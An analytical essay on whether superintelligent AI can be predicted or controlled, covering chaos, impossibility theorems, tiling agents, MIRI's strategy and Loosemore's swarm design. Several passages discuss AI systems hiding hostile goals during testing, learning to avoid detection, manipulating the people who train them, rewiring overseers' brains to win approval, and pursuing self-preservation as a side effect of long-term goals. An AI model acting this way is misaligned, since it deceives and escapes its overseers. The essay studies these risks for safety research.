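*Nearest unblocked strategy* limits the claim to systems that choose actions for their consequences, in domains too rich to describe completely, when the makers haven't fully specified what they value. In tic-tac-toe, blocking the centre square works perfectly because no other square plays the same role. For richer domains, the entry recommends permitting only kinds of action that people have approved, instead of blocking particular actions.

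*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* raises the possibility that a system that learns might infer from enough examples of forbidden actions what people would want to forbid next, including cases they never mentioned. It might also just learn to manipulate the people who supply the examples. The discussion of that essay gives a real case of the original problem, in which Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko repeatedly found a new strategy close to the old one after the organisers of a naval wargame changed the rules.

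### Outside the chessboard

It is easy to be confident about the result of a chess game because both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a player's past games show how often he wins. But in the open world, even a very intelligent agent may be unable to achieve what it wants.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. In tic-tac-toe no agent can outdo an ordinary person, because perfect play is easy. In chess an agent can play much better than the best humans. In pinball no agent, however intelligent, can plan more than a few bounces ahead, because tiny errors about the ball's path grow too quickly. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, apply the same reasoning to the weather, which simulations predict less accurately than historical averages do after about ten days. They suspect that some important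 parts of human behaviour are inherently unpredictable too. AI Impacts puts the typical time over which errors grow in networks of neurons at less than a second, so where a brain behaves chaotically, even the best possible copy would soon diverge from the original.

If this is right, it rules out one kind of story about superintelligence. In the story, a machine says something to its keeper that slightly changes his tone of voice with the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, and the machine ends up controlling factories. No agent could calculate such a chain in advance. Chaos would also make it harder to manipulate someone by simulating them first, though one reader of Heninger and Johnson pointed out that ordinary manipulators do well without simulating anyone.

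The friend driving to the airport can't predict the traffic either, but she gets there by watching the road and adjusting. Other readers of Heninger and Johnson made the same point about pinball: a good player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. They added that a sensible planner would avoid plans that depend on predicting unpredictable events. One of them noted that anyone who loses contact with a chaotic system soon loses control of it. AI Impacts likewise says that controlling the weather would mean adjusting the inputs every day. So chaos is mostly a problem for plans fixed in advance, and a machine that kept acting and observing could still steer a chaotic system as long as nobody cut off its access.

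AI Impacts reports that the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman went further, arguing that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, so humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligent system. They inferred this from Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts finds their conclusion unlikely, because chief executives may need other qualities, such as charisma, and many things that people do badly aren't inherently unpredictable. Chaos is a good reason to be less sure that a smarter system would get its way, especially over long periods, but it doesn't show that its advantage would be small.

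### A goal that nobody wrote

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win, because they had written the rule it used to compare positions. In 2008 Yudkowsky hoped to know a friendly AI's goals just as exactly, and he wanted to design one whose goals people could prove things about.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published in 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe modern AI systems as grown rather than crafted, because training, not an engineer, sets their weights. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from the book's online supplement, says that Deep Blue's engineers, by contrast, could have stated the entire meaning of every number in the program. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US government that recent advances had resolved the opacity of AI models. Researchers at leading laboratories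 called this false, and a partner at the firm later admitted that it was. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", as AFP's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* (2025) reported. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in September 2026 that developers still didn't know exactly how their models think.

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. Anyone can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its moves. They expect AIs acting in the world to become harder to predict in detail as they get smarter, but more likely to reach "whatever destination they were steering toward." People know that Stockfish is steering toward a win, but they would not know a trained system's destination,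 only that it will probably get there.

The system's makers know what they trained it to do, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training for a result doesn't produce a system that pursues that result. Their main analogy is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?* they describe an online poll with this offer: for one dollar, a million children around the world would each be born with one of the respondent's chromosomes, with their parents' consent. A parent passes on 23 chromosomes to each child, so accepting would pass on about as many genes as having 43,000 children. Of the more than 1,500 people who answered, 48.9% refused.

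The poll supports the claim that a selection process can produce minds indifferent to what it selected for, but it is weaker evidence about AI training. Nothing in evolution could check what creatures cared about and correct it, whereas developers examine a model's behaviour throughout training and can change the process when they dislike the result.

People who expect trained agents to have goals also disagree about what the goals would be. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of AI development, lists several candidates, including a distorted version of what the developers wrote, a desire for high scores in training, and aims that were only correlated with high scores. An observer who can't choose between these can still predict that the system will probably try to survive. Benjamin Todd, in *Why AI won’t do what we want by default*, points out that a system is more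 likely to achieve almost any long-term goal if it survives, so training for such goals is likely to produce self-preservation as a side effect.

This argument assumes that the system has a goal. Todd says a chess program has one in the sense that its moves make winning more likely, and that an AI trained to make money has one in the same sense. It is less clear that a chatbot does. In *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a July 2025 incident in which the chatbot Grok 3 began calling itself MechaHitler, to show how little developers can predict or control the systems they train. But the incident also counts against the comparison with Kasparov, who wants to win every game he plays, because a system whose character can change so abruptly isn't obviously pursuing a consistent goal.

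If current models have no stable goals, observers can't predict their actions or where those actions will lead. This problem is real, but it differs from the one in the book. Inconsistent mistakes don't add up to a plan, and researchers can measure how consistent a model's mistakes are. The chess argument applies much better to systems trained to pursue long-term goals on their own than to chatbots, and companies are now building such systems.

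### From weak systems to strong ones

*Context disaster*, another Arbital entry, argues that watching a system while it is too weak to cause much harm gives no statistical guarantee about how its stronger successor will behave. This answers the philosopher John Danaher's objection to predictions of catastrophe, which was that rigorous tests in a confined environment should show whether an AI is friendly. The entry compares the weak system and its successor to two different barrels. Random draws from one barrel support statistical guarantees about later draws from the same barrel but not about draws from the other, though they may still be informative if the two are alike.

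A system can fail without deceiving its makers. Suppose its real goal is to produce smiles. While it is weak, the best way to do so is to make people happy, and it passes every test honestly. Later it invents molecular machinery and can produce vast numbers of microscopic smiling faces instead. Its goal hasn't changed, but it now has an option that its makers never tested.

A system that understands its situation could also hide its goal. Yudkowsky's example is a stranger who is due to hand someone a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion. On Tuesday the worried recipient keeps asking him for five-dollar bills, and he keeps handing them over. By Bayes' rule,

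odds after the test = odds before × P(passes | honest) / P(passes | con man).

A competent con man passes the test as reliably as an honest person, so the fraction is about 1 and even a thousand five-dollar bills do not change the odds. Danaher worried that on this view no evidence could rule out a future betrayal. Yudkowsky agreed that outward behaviour couldn't, and said people would need other evidence, such as a record of the system's thoughts from before it learned to hide them.

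Barak (2025), who works on alignment at OpenAI, gives his quick impressions of the book in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. He objects to its sharp divisions and thinks the difference between "grown" and "crafted" is one of degree. Nobody fully understands Microsoft Windows either, with its tens of millions of lines of code, yet people can use it and change it. Developers have more control over their models than parents have over their children, he argues, and can often trace bad behaviour to its cause, such as a reward for passing coding tests. He also says that researchers no longer really expect models to misread their instructions as a malicious genie would, which weakens the heroin example. These points show that developers have some basis for predicting what a model will do, though they don't show what it would do with options it has never had.

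Barak's central claim is that people will have many chances to get safety right. Models improve gradually, and companies give them more responsibility a little at a time. The book's scenario would require a long series of models to hide hostile aims perfectly, and current models "are not perfect at anything." Several companies would also have many copies, and some would get caught.

Suppose a hostile system gives itself away in only one test out of a hundred. Its chance of getting through 500 independent tests undetected is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so a clean record favours honesty by roughly 150 to 1. Good behaviour is poor evidence only if the system hides its aims almost flawlessly, or if its mistakes are so closely linked that 500 tests give little more evidence than a few independent ones.

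Some replies to Barak challenge this optimism. A researcher who co-wrote a study he cited, on models that covertly pursue their own aims, expected that observed misbehaviour would fall to zero as models became more aware of their situation. That would look like progress even if the underlying problem remained. Companies also have commercial reasons to train away the misbehaviour they see, but this could teach a model either to behave well or to avoid being caught. Barak accepts that things could still go badly, and wrote that humanity is "perfectly capable of blowing all its shots."

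The disagreement also depends on timing. *The Problem*, a 2025 statement from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AIs have tended to spend little or no time at the level of top human professionals before far surpassing them. A critic in the discussion of *The Problem* replied that if AIs of roughly human ability exist for several years first, superhuman ones will arrive in a very different world that already contains those earlier systems. That period may have begun, though nobody knows how long it will last. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's president thought its new model, GPT-6 Astra, could qualify as artificial general intelligence.

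Yudkowsky answered Barak that even if progress is gradual, people at some point pass from failures they can learn from to failures that kill them, and what they learned before has to hold afterwards. He is right that they can't test this step in advance, but that doesn't make failure likely. Another participant remarked that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The reply was that an AI able to take over would have a reason to behave differently, because it would expect to succeed. Whether it had such a reason would depend on its goals.

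## What the impossibility theorems do and do not rule out

Loosemore and Yudkowsky argued mostly from analogies and thought experiments, but other researchers have looked for a proof. Starting from two theorems about computer programs, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 and Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, they conclude that nobody can guarantee the safety of an advanced AI. The theorems are true, but they concern methods that must work for every possible program. People who build an AI need to know about only one program, which they can design with a safety proof in mind.

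### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which. Consider a program that tries every combination of positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* above 2, and stops if it finds that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ. Running it can't show that it never stops, because a program that hasn't stopped after a year might stop tomorrow. It will never stop, but mathematicians knew this only after Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, about 350 years after Fermat stated it.

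The halting problem is to write a single checker that can always determine correctly, in finite time, whether a given program would finish on a given input. Turing proved that no such checker can exist. If there were one, called H, we could write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P would finish when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs yes, and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it therefore loops forever if H predicts that it will finish, and stops if H predicts that it will loop forever. H is wrong in both cases, so no checker is always right.

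Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if no checker gets every case right. Many individual cases may still be easy.

### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this result to AI. It describes a control program that lets a machine act only if its actions won't harm people. The control program needs a checker, Harm(R, D), that decides whether program R will do harm when it runs on data D.

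Suppose that such a checker exists, and that we want to know whether some program T finishes on input I. We write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I, with no connection to the outside world.
2. Carry out a harmful act.

Step 1 can't hurt anyone, and the program reaches step 2 only if step 1 finishes. The new program therefore does harm exactly when T finishes on I. We give its text to the harm checker without running it, and learn from the answer whether T finishes on I. Since T and I could be anything, the harm checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So no harm checker can work for every program.

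This proof doesn't depend on what harm is, and would work just as well if step 2 printed the letter X. More generally, by Rice's theorem, no checker can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The proof uses the same method. Suppose that a program that loops forever lacks the property, and choose a program G that has it. Then build a program that first runs T on I and then runs G on its own input. This program has the property if T finishes and lacks it otherwise, so a checker for the property would again solve the halting problem. (If the endless loop has the property, choose a G that lacks it.) The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which anyone can check.

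### One program and all programs

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that total containment is impossible in principle. But a superintelligence would be one program, or a few, and their theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving something about a particular program. For example, Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that a program searching for exceptions to it will never find one. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a checker must simulate a program to learn what it will do, but Wiles's proof shows that this isn't always necessary.

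They try to close this gap by further assuming that the machine can simulate any other program, that its input may contain any program, and that it can do at least one harmful act. The problem then arises for a single machine, because nobody can decide in general which inputs would lead it to do harm. But a machine can run any program without giving that program access to every action. A web browser runs whatever code a page sends it, and nobody can work out in general what that code will compute. If the browser gives the code no instruction for reading the user's files, the code can't read them. Real browsers have had flaws that let code get around such limits, but those were mistakes in particular programs, not consequences of Turing's theorem.

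The same confusion appears in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, which infers from Turing's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. But a program that prints "hello" and stops is predictable, even if it is written in a language that can express undecidable problems.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can prove things about restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless against epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering that no theorem about computation supports.

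Their own example of a hard problem shows both what the theorems rule out and what they leave possible. Among simple machines with a given number of internal states, the "busy beaver" is the one that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2021 mathematicians had identified them only for machines with fewer than five states, and about 40 five-state machines remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled every remaining case with a computer-checked proof. The winner, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, was a machine that two researchers had found in 1989. So people can prove things about particular programs even when the general problem is undecidable, but it took 35 years to do this for programs far smaller than any AI.

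Engineers can also avoid the limit in Rice's theorem by accepting a checker that rejects some safe programs. The theorem rules out a checker that always gives an answer and is always right, but it allows one that approves a program only when it finds a proof of safety and rejects everything else. Such a checker never approves a dangerous program, and its mistaken rejections are acceptable if designers write programs whose safety is easy to prove.

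### Predicting a smarter agent

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers a separate argument that doesn't use the halting problem. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. His proof, which builds on Yudkowsky's point about chess, is that anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would be as smart as it is, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

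The proof establishes very little, because it rules out only perfect prediction. Someone who foresees 99 decisions in 100 might still be far less capable than the system, if the system's advantage lies in the one they miss. The proof also equates matching a system's decisions with being equally smart. But someone who ran an exact copy of the program on the same inputs could then announce every decision without any insight of their own. One could object that the copy, not the person, makes the predictions, but the proof doesn't define what counts as a prediction.

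Yampolskiy later helped point out some of these weaknesses. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list the proof as not fully rigorous and question its definition of "superhuman". They note that the proof leaves room for imperfect but good enough predictions, and ask how much predictability would be sufficient. Yampolskiy had already accepted in the 2019 paper that people could predict such a system better than chance. He also cited work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some computationally irreducible automata become predictable if one ignores their small-scale detail.

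If a chess program always picks from a list of legal moves, we can prove that its next move will be legal without knowing which move it will be. Similarly, if every action available to a system is safe, its makers don't need to know which one it will choose. So Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI an impossibility" doesn't follow. It is doubtful that anyone could list only safe actions for a system operating in the real world, but that is because "safe" is hard to define rather than because the system is hard to predict.

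The survey sorts impossibility results by the kind of limit behind them. Turing's and Rice's theorems are limits on deduction, and Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that such results rule out only 100% guarantees. They class the unpredictability of superhuman AI as a limit on induction, or learning from examples. The best-known limits on induction are the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem is given the same weight. Most of those possible problems have no pattern to learn. The survey notes that some methods do better than others when problems have structure, as real-world problems usually do.

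### Machines that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that Rice's theorem rules out a general method for sorting arbitrary AI systems into safe and unsafe ones. But they argue that engineers could start with a few components that provably have a desired property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. Engineers could build infinitely many different systems this way, and all of them would have the property.

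Ordinary neural networks already have one such property, because they always stop. Each layer performs a fixed number of simple operations, so a finite stack of layers does too. An input with a fixed length of *L* bits has 2ᴸ possible values. In principle, an engineer could run the network on all of them and pass each output to a "judge", a program that approves or rejects it. This would always settle whether the network meets the judge's standard, so the problem is decidable. But even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 points has 784 bits, which allows about 10²³⁶ different images, too many to test one by one. Melo and colleagues suggest checking whole regions of inputs at once, and researchers have used such shortcuts to prove limited properties of real networks.

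The paper also proposes an easier method, running the judge while the system is in use. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a standard output that the judge is known to approve. This gives a guarantee for every input without checking any in advance. The paper acknowledges that writing the judge is the main difficulty. A judge can easily check that a number lies between 0 and 1, but to check that a piece of advice will never hurt anyone, it would have to predict what people will do with the advice. The method therefore moves the hard problem from the AI to the judge.

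Loops can remove the guarantee that a system stops. A language model produces one fragment of text at a time, and the surrounding program keeps running it until it produces an end marker. Because that might never happen, operators set a maximum length. An AI agent adds another loop, in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Some developers also add the word "Wait" when a model is about to finish, so that it continues reasoning.

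Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. Another of their proposals is to give the system the goal of maximising

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that rises with time until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter is much the better idea, because it works whatever the system is trying to do. The formula guarantees nothing unless training produces a system that really pursues it.

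The paper's title is also slightly too strong, because guaranteeing that programs stop doesn't make their safety decidable if inputs can be any length. For any program T and input I, we can write a program that accepts a whole number *n*, runs T on I for at most *n* steps, and then does harm if T has finished and stops harmlessly if it hasn't. This program always stops, but some value of *n* leads to harm exactly when T finishes on I. A checker that could decide whether always-stopping programs are safe on every input would therefore solve the halting problem. To make safety decidable, engineers must limit the size of the inputs as well as the running time.

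Real machines have both limits, and finite memory too, so their behaviour is always decidable in principle, but this helps very little in practice. A memory of one million bits, tiny by modern standards, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping the number nearer 2⁸⁰, but even then a computer checking a billion states a second would need about 38 million years. They also acknowledge that a machine that always stops may still be badly misaligned, although it is then possible for its makers to find out.

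Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, rejects this approach as a basis for safe general AI. He grants that a checker can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though the problem is PSPACE-hard, so every known method takes impossibly long in the worst cases. His main objection is that a general AI would rewrite itself. Its makers would then need a guarantee that also covered whatever it became, and a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot implies that no method can establish such guarantees across all finite systems. He adds that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would also be a general AI and need its own supervisor.

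But this is another theorem about all systems. A single machine with fixed memory can turn into only finitely many others, and its makers could require a proof of safety before it accepts any change. Gumbau Mezquita would answer that a machine under such a rule is no longer fully general, since he defines general AI as capable of open-ended self-modification. His conclusion holds under that definition, but it doesn't apply to a very capable system whose makers control how it changes. For such a system, the main difficulty is finding the proofs. Worst-case results don't show how hard that is, because designers can choose systems that are easier to check.

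### Whether general AI is possible at all

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make the much bolder claim that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They say nobody will ever build a machine with even the general abilities of a crow. In their view, the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. They hold that no such model is possible for a complex system like the brain.

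Like Loosemore, who denied that his argument was about computability, they start from the complexity of the brain. But they compare their result to the impossibility of solving the halting problem, and this comparison fails. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport separates two meanings of "cannot". People may not know any mathematics that would model a complex system, or there may be a proof that no such mathematics could exist. He finds that the book asserts the second but gives evidence only for the first. For the claim that future mathematics won't do better, it relies partly on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

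Rapaport also denies that general AI needs an emulation. An emulation goes through the same internal steps as the original, whereas a simulation only has to produce the same results. People manage with incomplete models of the world, and an AI could do the same. He compares the book's argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough. Landgrebe and Smith have since replied that they never demanded perfection. They maintain that mathematics can't provide a usable model of any complex system, not even of a parrot facing a new situation while foraging.

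Later developments count heavily against them. According to passages that Rapaport quotes, they considered mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for general AI, and thought it impossible even to begin collecting the data to train a network that could respond appropriately in any conversation. As of 2026, language models can converse on almost any subject and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These proofs weren't in the training data, so the models aren't merely repeating it. They still make mistakes that no competent person would make, and people disagree about whether they amount to general intelligence, but they have far exceeded the limits that the book set for conversation.

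Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep the core argument in their second edition and present it as already applying to models such as ChatGPT. They can still say that the models don't understand what they write, but that is a different claim from saying that no machine could respond appropriately.

The mistake in their argument was to assume that engineers can build only what they can model. The developers of language models had no predictive model of the brain or of their own systems, yet training produced the abilities. The reassurance in the book's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, depended on the idea that a mind too complex to predict would also be too complex to build.

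## Early designs: provable goals, weak constraints and stepwise experiment

If people can build a mind they can't predict, they need a way to decide when it is safe enough to run. In the 2005 debate, Wilson and Yudkowsky wanted a proof that the machine's goals would stay within set limits. Loosemore wanted to spread the machine's motives over so many small influences that no single mistake could determine its behavior. Goertzel wanted to build limited systems and develop a theory from observing how they behaved.

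### Goals within bounds

In September 2005 Wilson wrote that whatever a system is trying to bring about must stay within a certain region. This was less than his critics supposed he was asking for. Designers would not have to predict the system's thoughts or actions, and he was happy for all kinds of emergence to occur inside the limits. He gave two reasons for wanting a strong assurance about goals. A goal system that can change will change unpredictably unless it is tightly constrained, and people who feel sure that something will work but have no technical argument for why are usually wrong.

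He hoped to get this assurance from a design that was "causally clean". He didn't define the term fully, but he described restricting how components can interact when designers combine them, so that a combination of sound parts is itself sound. In ordinary software, for comparison, if the part of a payroll program that calculates tax can only receive a salary and return a number, an engineer can check it once and rely on it wherever it is used. If the tax code can also overwrite any other part of the program, the engineer learns very little from checking the other parts separately.

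Wilson proposed causal cleanness in answer to Loosemore's claim that the adaptive parts of a mind will always tangle. The requirement ruled out, or made hard to use, most of the powerful methods Wilson knew, including genetic algorithms, which breed programs by random variation and selection, and neural networks that change their own connections. At first he thought no practical design could meet it, but he later came to believe, as a personal opinion, that those methods had equally good or better substitutes. The AI systems that eventually succeeded were neural networks in which almost any weight can affect almost any output. Nobody has built a clean system with comparable abilities, though this doesn't show that a clean design is impossible.

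Yudkowsky did not want to prove everything about a machine either. In an October 2013 conversation with several critics, which his institute, MIRI (2014), later published, he said that if one subsystem produces mathematical proofs and another checks them, it doesn't matter how the first one works, as long as it can't break out and interfere with the rest. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, asked whether a vision system based on a neural network would make the whole machine unsafe. Yudkowsky was basically happy to include one if it only reported on the world and made no decisions. He wanted the most rigour for the parts that rewrite the machine, because one error there could permanently change its goals.

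He doubted that anyone could add this rigour to a large system built without it. Jacob Steinhardt, another critic, thought it was a matter of degree, and that more technical research on safety would let engineers introduce it later. Companies now work on Steinhardt's assumption, since they first train a model to predict text and then shape its behaviour.

A proof that a machine's goals are stable would not show that the goals are good. Wilson treated stability and the choice of goals as separate problems. He supported Yudkowsky's work on keeping goals stable but doubted Yudkowsky's ideas about which goals to choose. A machine with a provably stable bad goal would be worse than one whose goals might drift, because there would be no hope of the bad goal changing.

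### Why a machine can't simply trust its successor

Safety is especially hard to prove for a machine that designs its own successor. Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove the action is safe, and it is designing a smarter version of itself that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's actions one by one because it can't foresee them, so it needs a general argument that whatever the successor does will be safe. Researchers call this the problem of tiling agents, because each agent repeats the design of the one before, like tiles on a floor.

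Let T be the axioms and rules of proof that both machines use. The argument seems easy:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes will be safe.

The first step follows from the successor's program. The machine has to prove the second step, that T is trustworthy, using T itself. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T includes basic arithmetic and proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T already proves P. So the machine can prove the second step for a particular action only if it can already prove directly that the action is safe. To prove it for all actions at once, T would have to prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

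Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, according to which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true". If we add to T the assumption that P is false, the enlarged system can prove that T doesn't prove P. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because the added assumption leads to a contradiction only if T proves P. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves P.

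Even if T proves that releasing a certain poison is unsafe, the machine can't prove in T that its successor will never release the poison. To do so, it would have to rule out a proof in T that releasing the poison is safe, which would mean proving that T is consistent.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013, and LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains it as the inability of agents with the same axioms to trust each other. One way around it is to give the first machine an extra axiom stating that whatever T proves safe is safe. That machine can then approve a successor that uses plain T, but the successor lacks the extra axiom, so it can't approve another machine like itself. A machine that starts with ten such axioms, each covering what the system below it proves safe, can approve a chain of ten successors before the axioms run out.

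A designer could start with a billion axioms, so the obstacle might never halt a real machine. It mattered more as a sign that researchers lacked a theory of how a reasoner can sensibly trust another one just like it. People show this kind of trust whenever they rely on their future selves to carry out a plan. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of MIRI treated the obstacle as part of a wider problem they called Vingean reflection, which is how an agent can reason reliably about a smarter successor whose actions it can't predict.

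Löb's theorem concerns proof and does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts this point and sets out to show when such an agent would have no incentive to rewrite itself. Its first result concerns an agent that chooses a complete policy in advance, specifying what it will do after every possible observation. The result assumes that a policy's value depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without any rewriting. Both have the same value, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

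Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that settles every choice at once never has to trust a later self whose decisions it can't foresee. They also prove a version for an agent that decides one situation at a time, but only by assuming that its separate decisions never work against each other. They think the result depends too heavily on that assumption, and that tiling theorems have "a long way to go" before anyone can draw significant practical advice from them.

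### The institute gives up on finishing in time

The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) presented problems of this kind as the groundwork for a safe superintelligence. In 2017 the institute started new lines of research that its leaders found more exciting. MIRI (2020) reported that Soares, then its executive director, thought these had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as their main effort. He was referring to the research begun in 2017, not the earlier theorems, but the institute had no other plan that it expected to work.

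MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy change were the institute's new top priority. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote that the aim was to convince the major powers to shut that development down worldwide. By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" without such an effort, though it still supported some technical research.

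Wilson had planned for failure differently. In 2005 he wrote that if bounding a machine's goals proved impossible, he would agree that development should go ahead with the best probabilistic methods available, perhaps after an attempt to enhance human intelligence. MIRI's lack of success is only weak evidence that a proof is impossible, because the institute is small, but it is a good reason not to rely on having one soon. Whether to go ahead without a proof depends on how dangerous an unproved machine would be, and Wilson thought that an AI built by relying on emergence would probably be hostile to human goals. That belief is hard to reconcile with his fallback and fits MIRI's call for a halt better.

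### Many small influences

Loosemore thought the designs his opponents feared were dangerous because a few explicit statements governed everything. A conventional planning program keeps its current goals in a stack. It breaks the top goal into smaller ones and works through them until it has achieved the original goal. Loosemore wanted a motivational system, separate from this stack, to determine what the machine cared about.

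Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, called his alternative "swarm relaxation". Its elements need not stand for anything a person could name. They are connected by weak constraints, each of which has a small influence on a decision but can't settle it alone. The elements keep adjusting their states until together they satisfy the constraints as well as they can. People seem to read in a similar way. A smudged letter halfway between H and A looks like an H in the middle of THE and an A in the middle of CAT, because the neighbouring letters and the reader's knowledge of words each slightly favour that reading. Loosemore expected the machine's motives to work this way too, so its values would take account of a great deal of context.

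Simple arithmetic shows the attraction of using many weak constraints. Suppose a machine judges a plan by a vote of a thousand considerations, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong. The chance that at least half are wrong is less than one in 10²²⁰, whereas a machine that relies on a single consideration will be wrong one time in ten.

But this calculation fails if the errors have a common cause, so weak constraints protect much less well against shared mistakes than against isolated ones. For example, a machine might learn all thousand considerations from people who reward flattery. A machine that searches for the highest-scoring plan will also tend to find plans on which many considerations err in the same direction. Image-recognition networks already combine very large numbers of small influences. Yet since 2013 researchers have been able to make them misidentify a picture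 by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice, because the tiny effects of those changes add up.

### The Maverick Nanny

The title of Loosemore's paper refers to a scenario from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who wrote in the *New Yorker* in 2012 that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argued that the story is incoherent. A machine clever enough to be unstoppable, he said, would know that its reasoning is fallible, because its abstract concepts are imprecise, its probabilities contain errors, and it often has to cut its searches short.

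Suppose the programmers tell this machine that the drip is plainly the result of a design error. The story can continue only if the machine replies that it doesn't care. Loosemore called the assumption behind this reply the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which a machine never reconsiders a conclusion it has reached. He thought that no coherent mind could know it was fallible and act as if it weren't, and that a machine that tried would notice the contradiction and redesign itself along swarm lines. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the essay, adds that such a machine would have ignored inconvenient evidence throughout its development and would never have become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

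A commenter on the longer essay gave the standard reply. Suppose the programmers try to define benevolence in code, get it wrong, and build a machine to maximise whatever the code describes. The machine may understand perfectly well that they meant something else, but it has no reason to pursue that instead, because its goal is to maximise what they wrote.

This reply rebuts the charge of incoherence. A machine can doubt all its factual beliefs, and even revise them when its programmers object, without doubting its goal. If it learns that its makers wanted something else, it has gained another true belief about the world, which affects its choices only if it wants what its makers want. Similarly, most people who learn that evolution selected them for passing on their genes don't change their plans.

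Loosemore replied that the commenter was only repeating the position that the essay had demolished. He gave a better defence elsewhere in the discussion, arguing that designers should build empathy into the machine. Leaving it out, he said, would be like designing a bridge without trying to use materials that could bear a person's weight. He added the condition that the designers must know what empathy is and how to design it, which Yudkowsky's side thought nobody knew.

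He also proposed "checking code", which would compare the machine's plans with what its programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had called a similar idea extremely good, but he worried that a machine built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore answered that rewiring someone's brain is an action too, so the machine would have to ask permission first. His answer works for a machine that must pass the check before every action and can't remove it, but not for the kind Yudkowsky described, which simply tries to get as much approval as possible. The safety of Loosemore's design therefore depends on whether engineers can make the check hold against a system more capable than they are.

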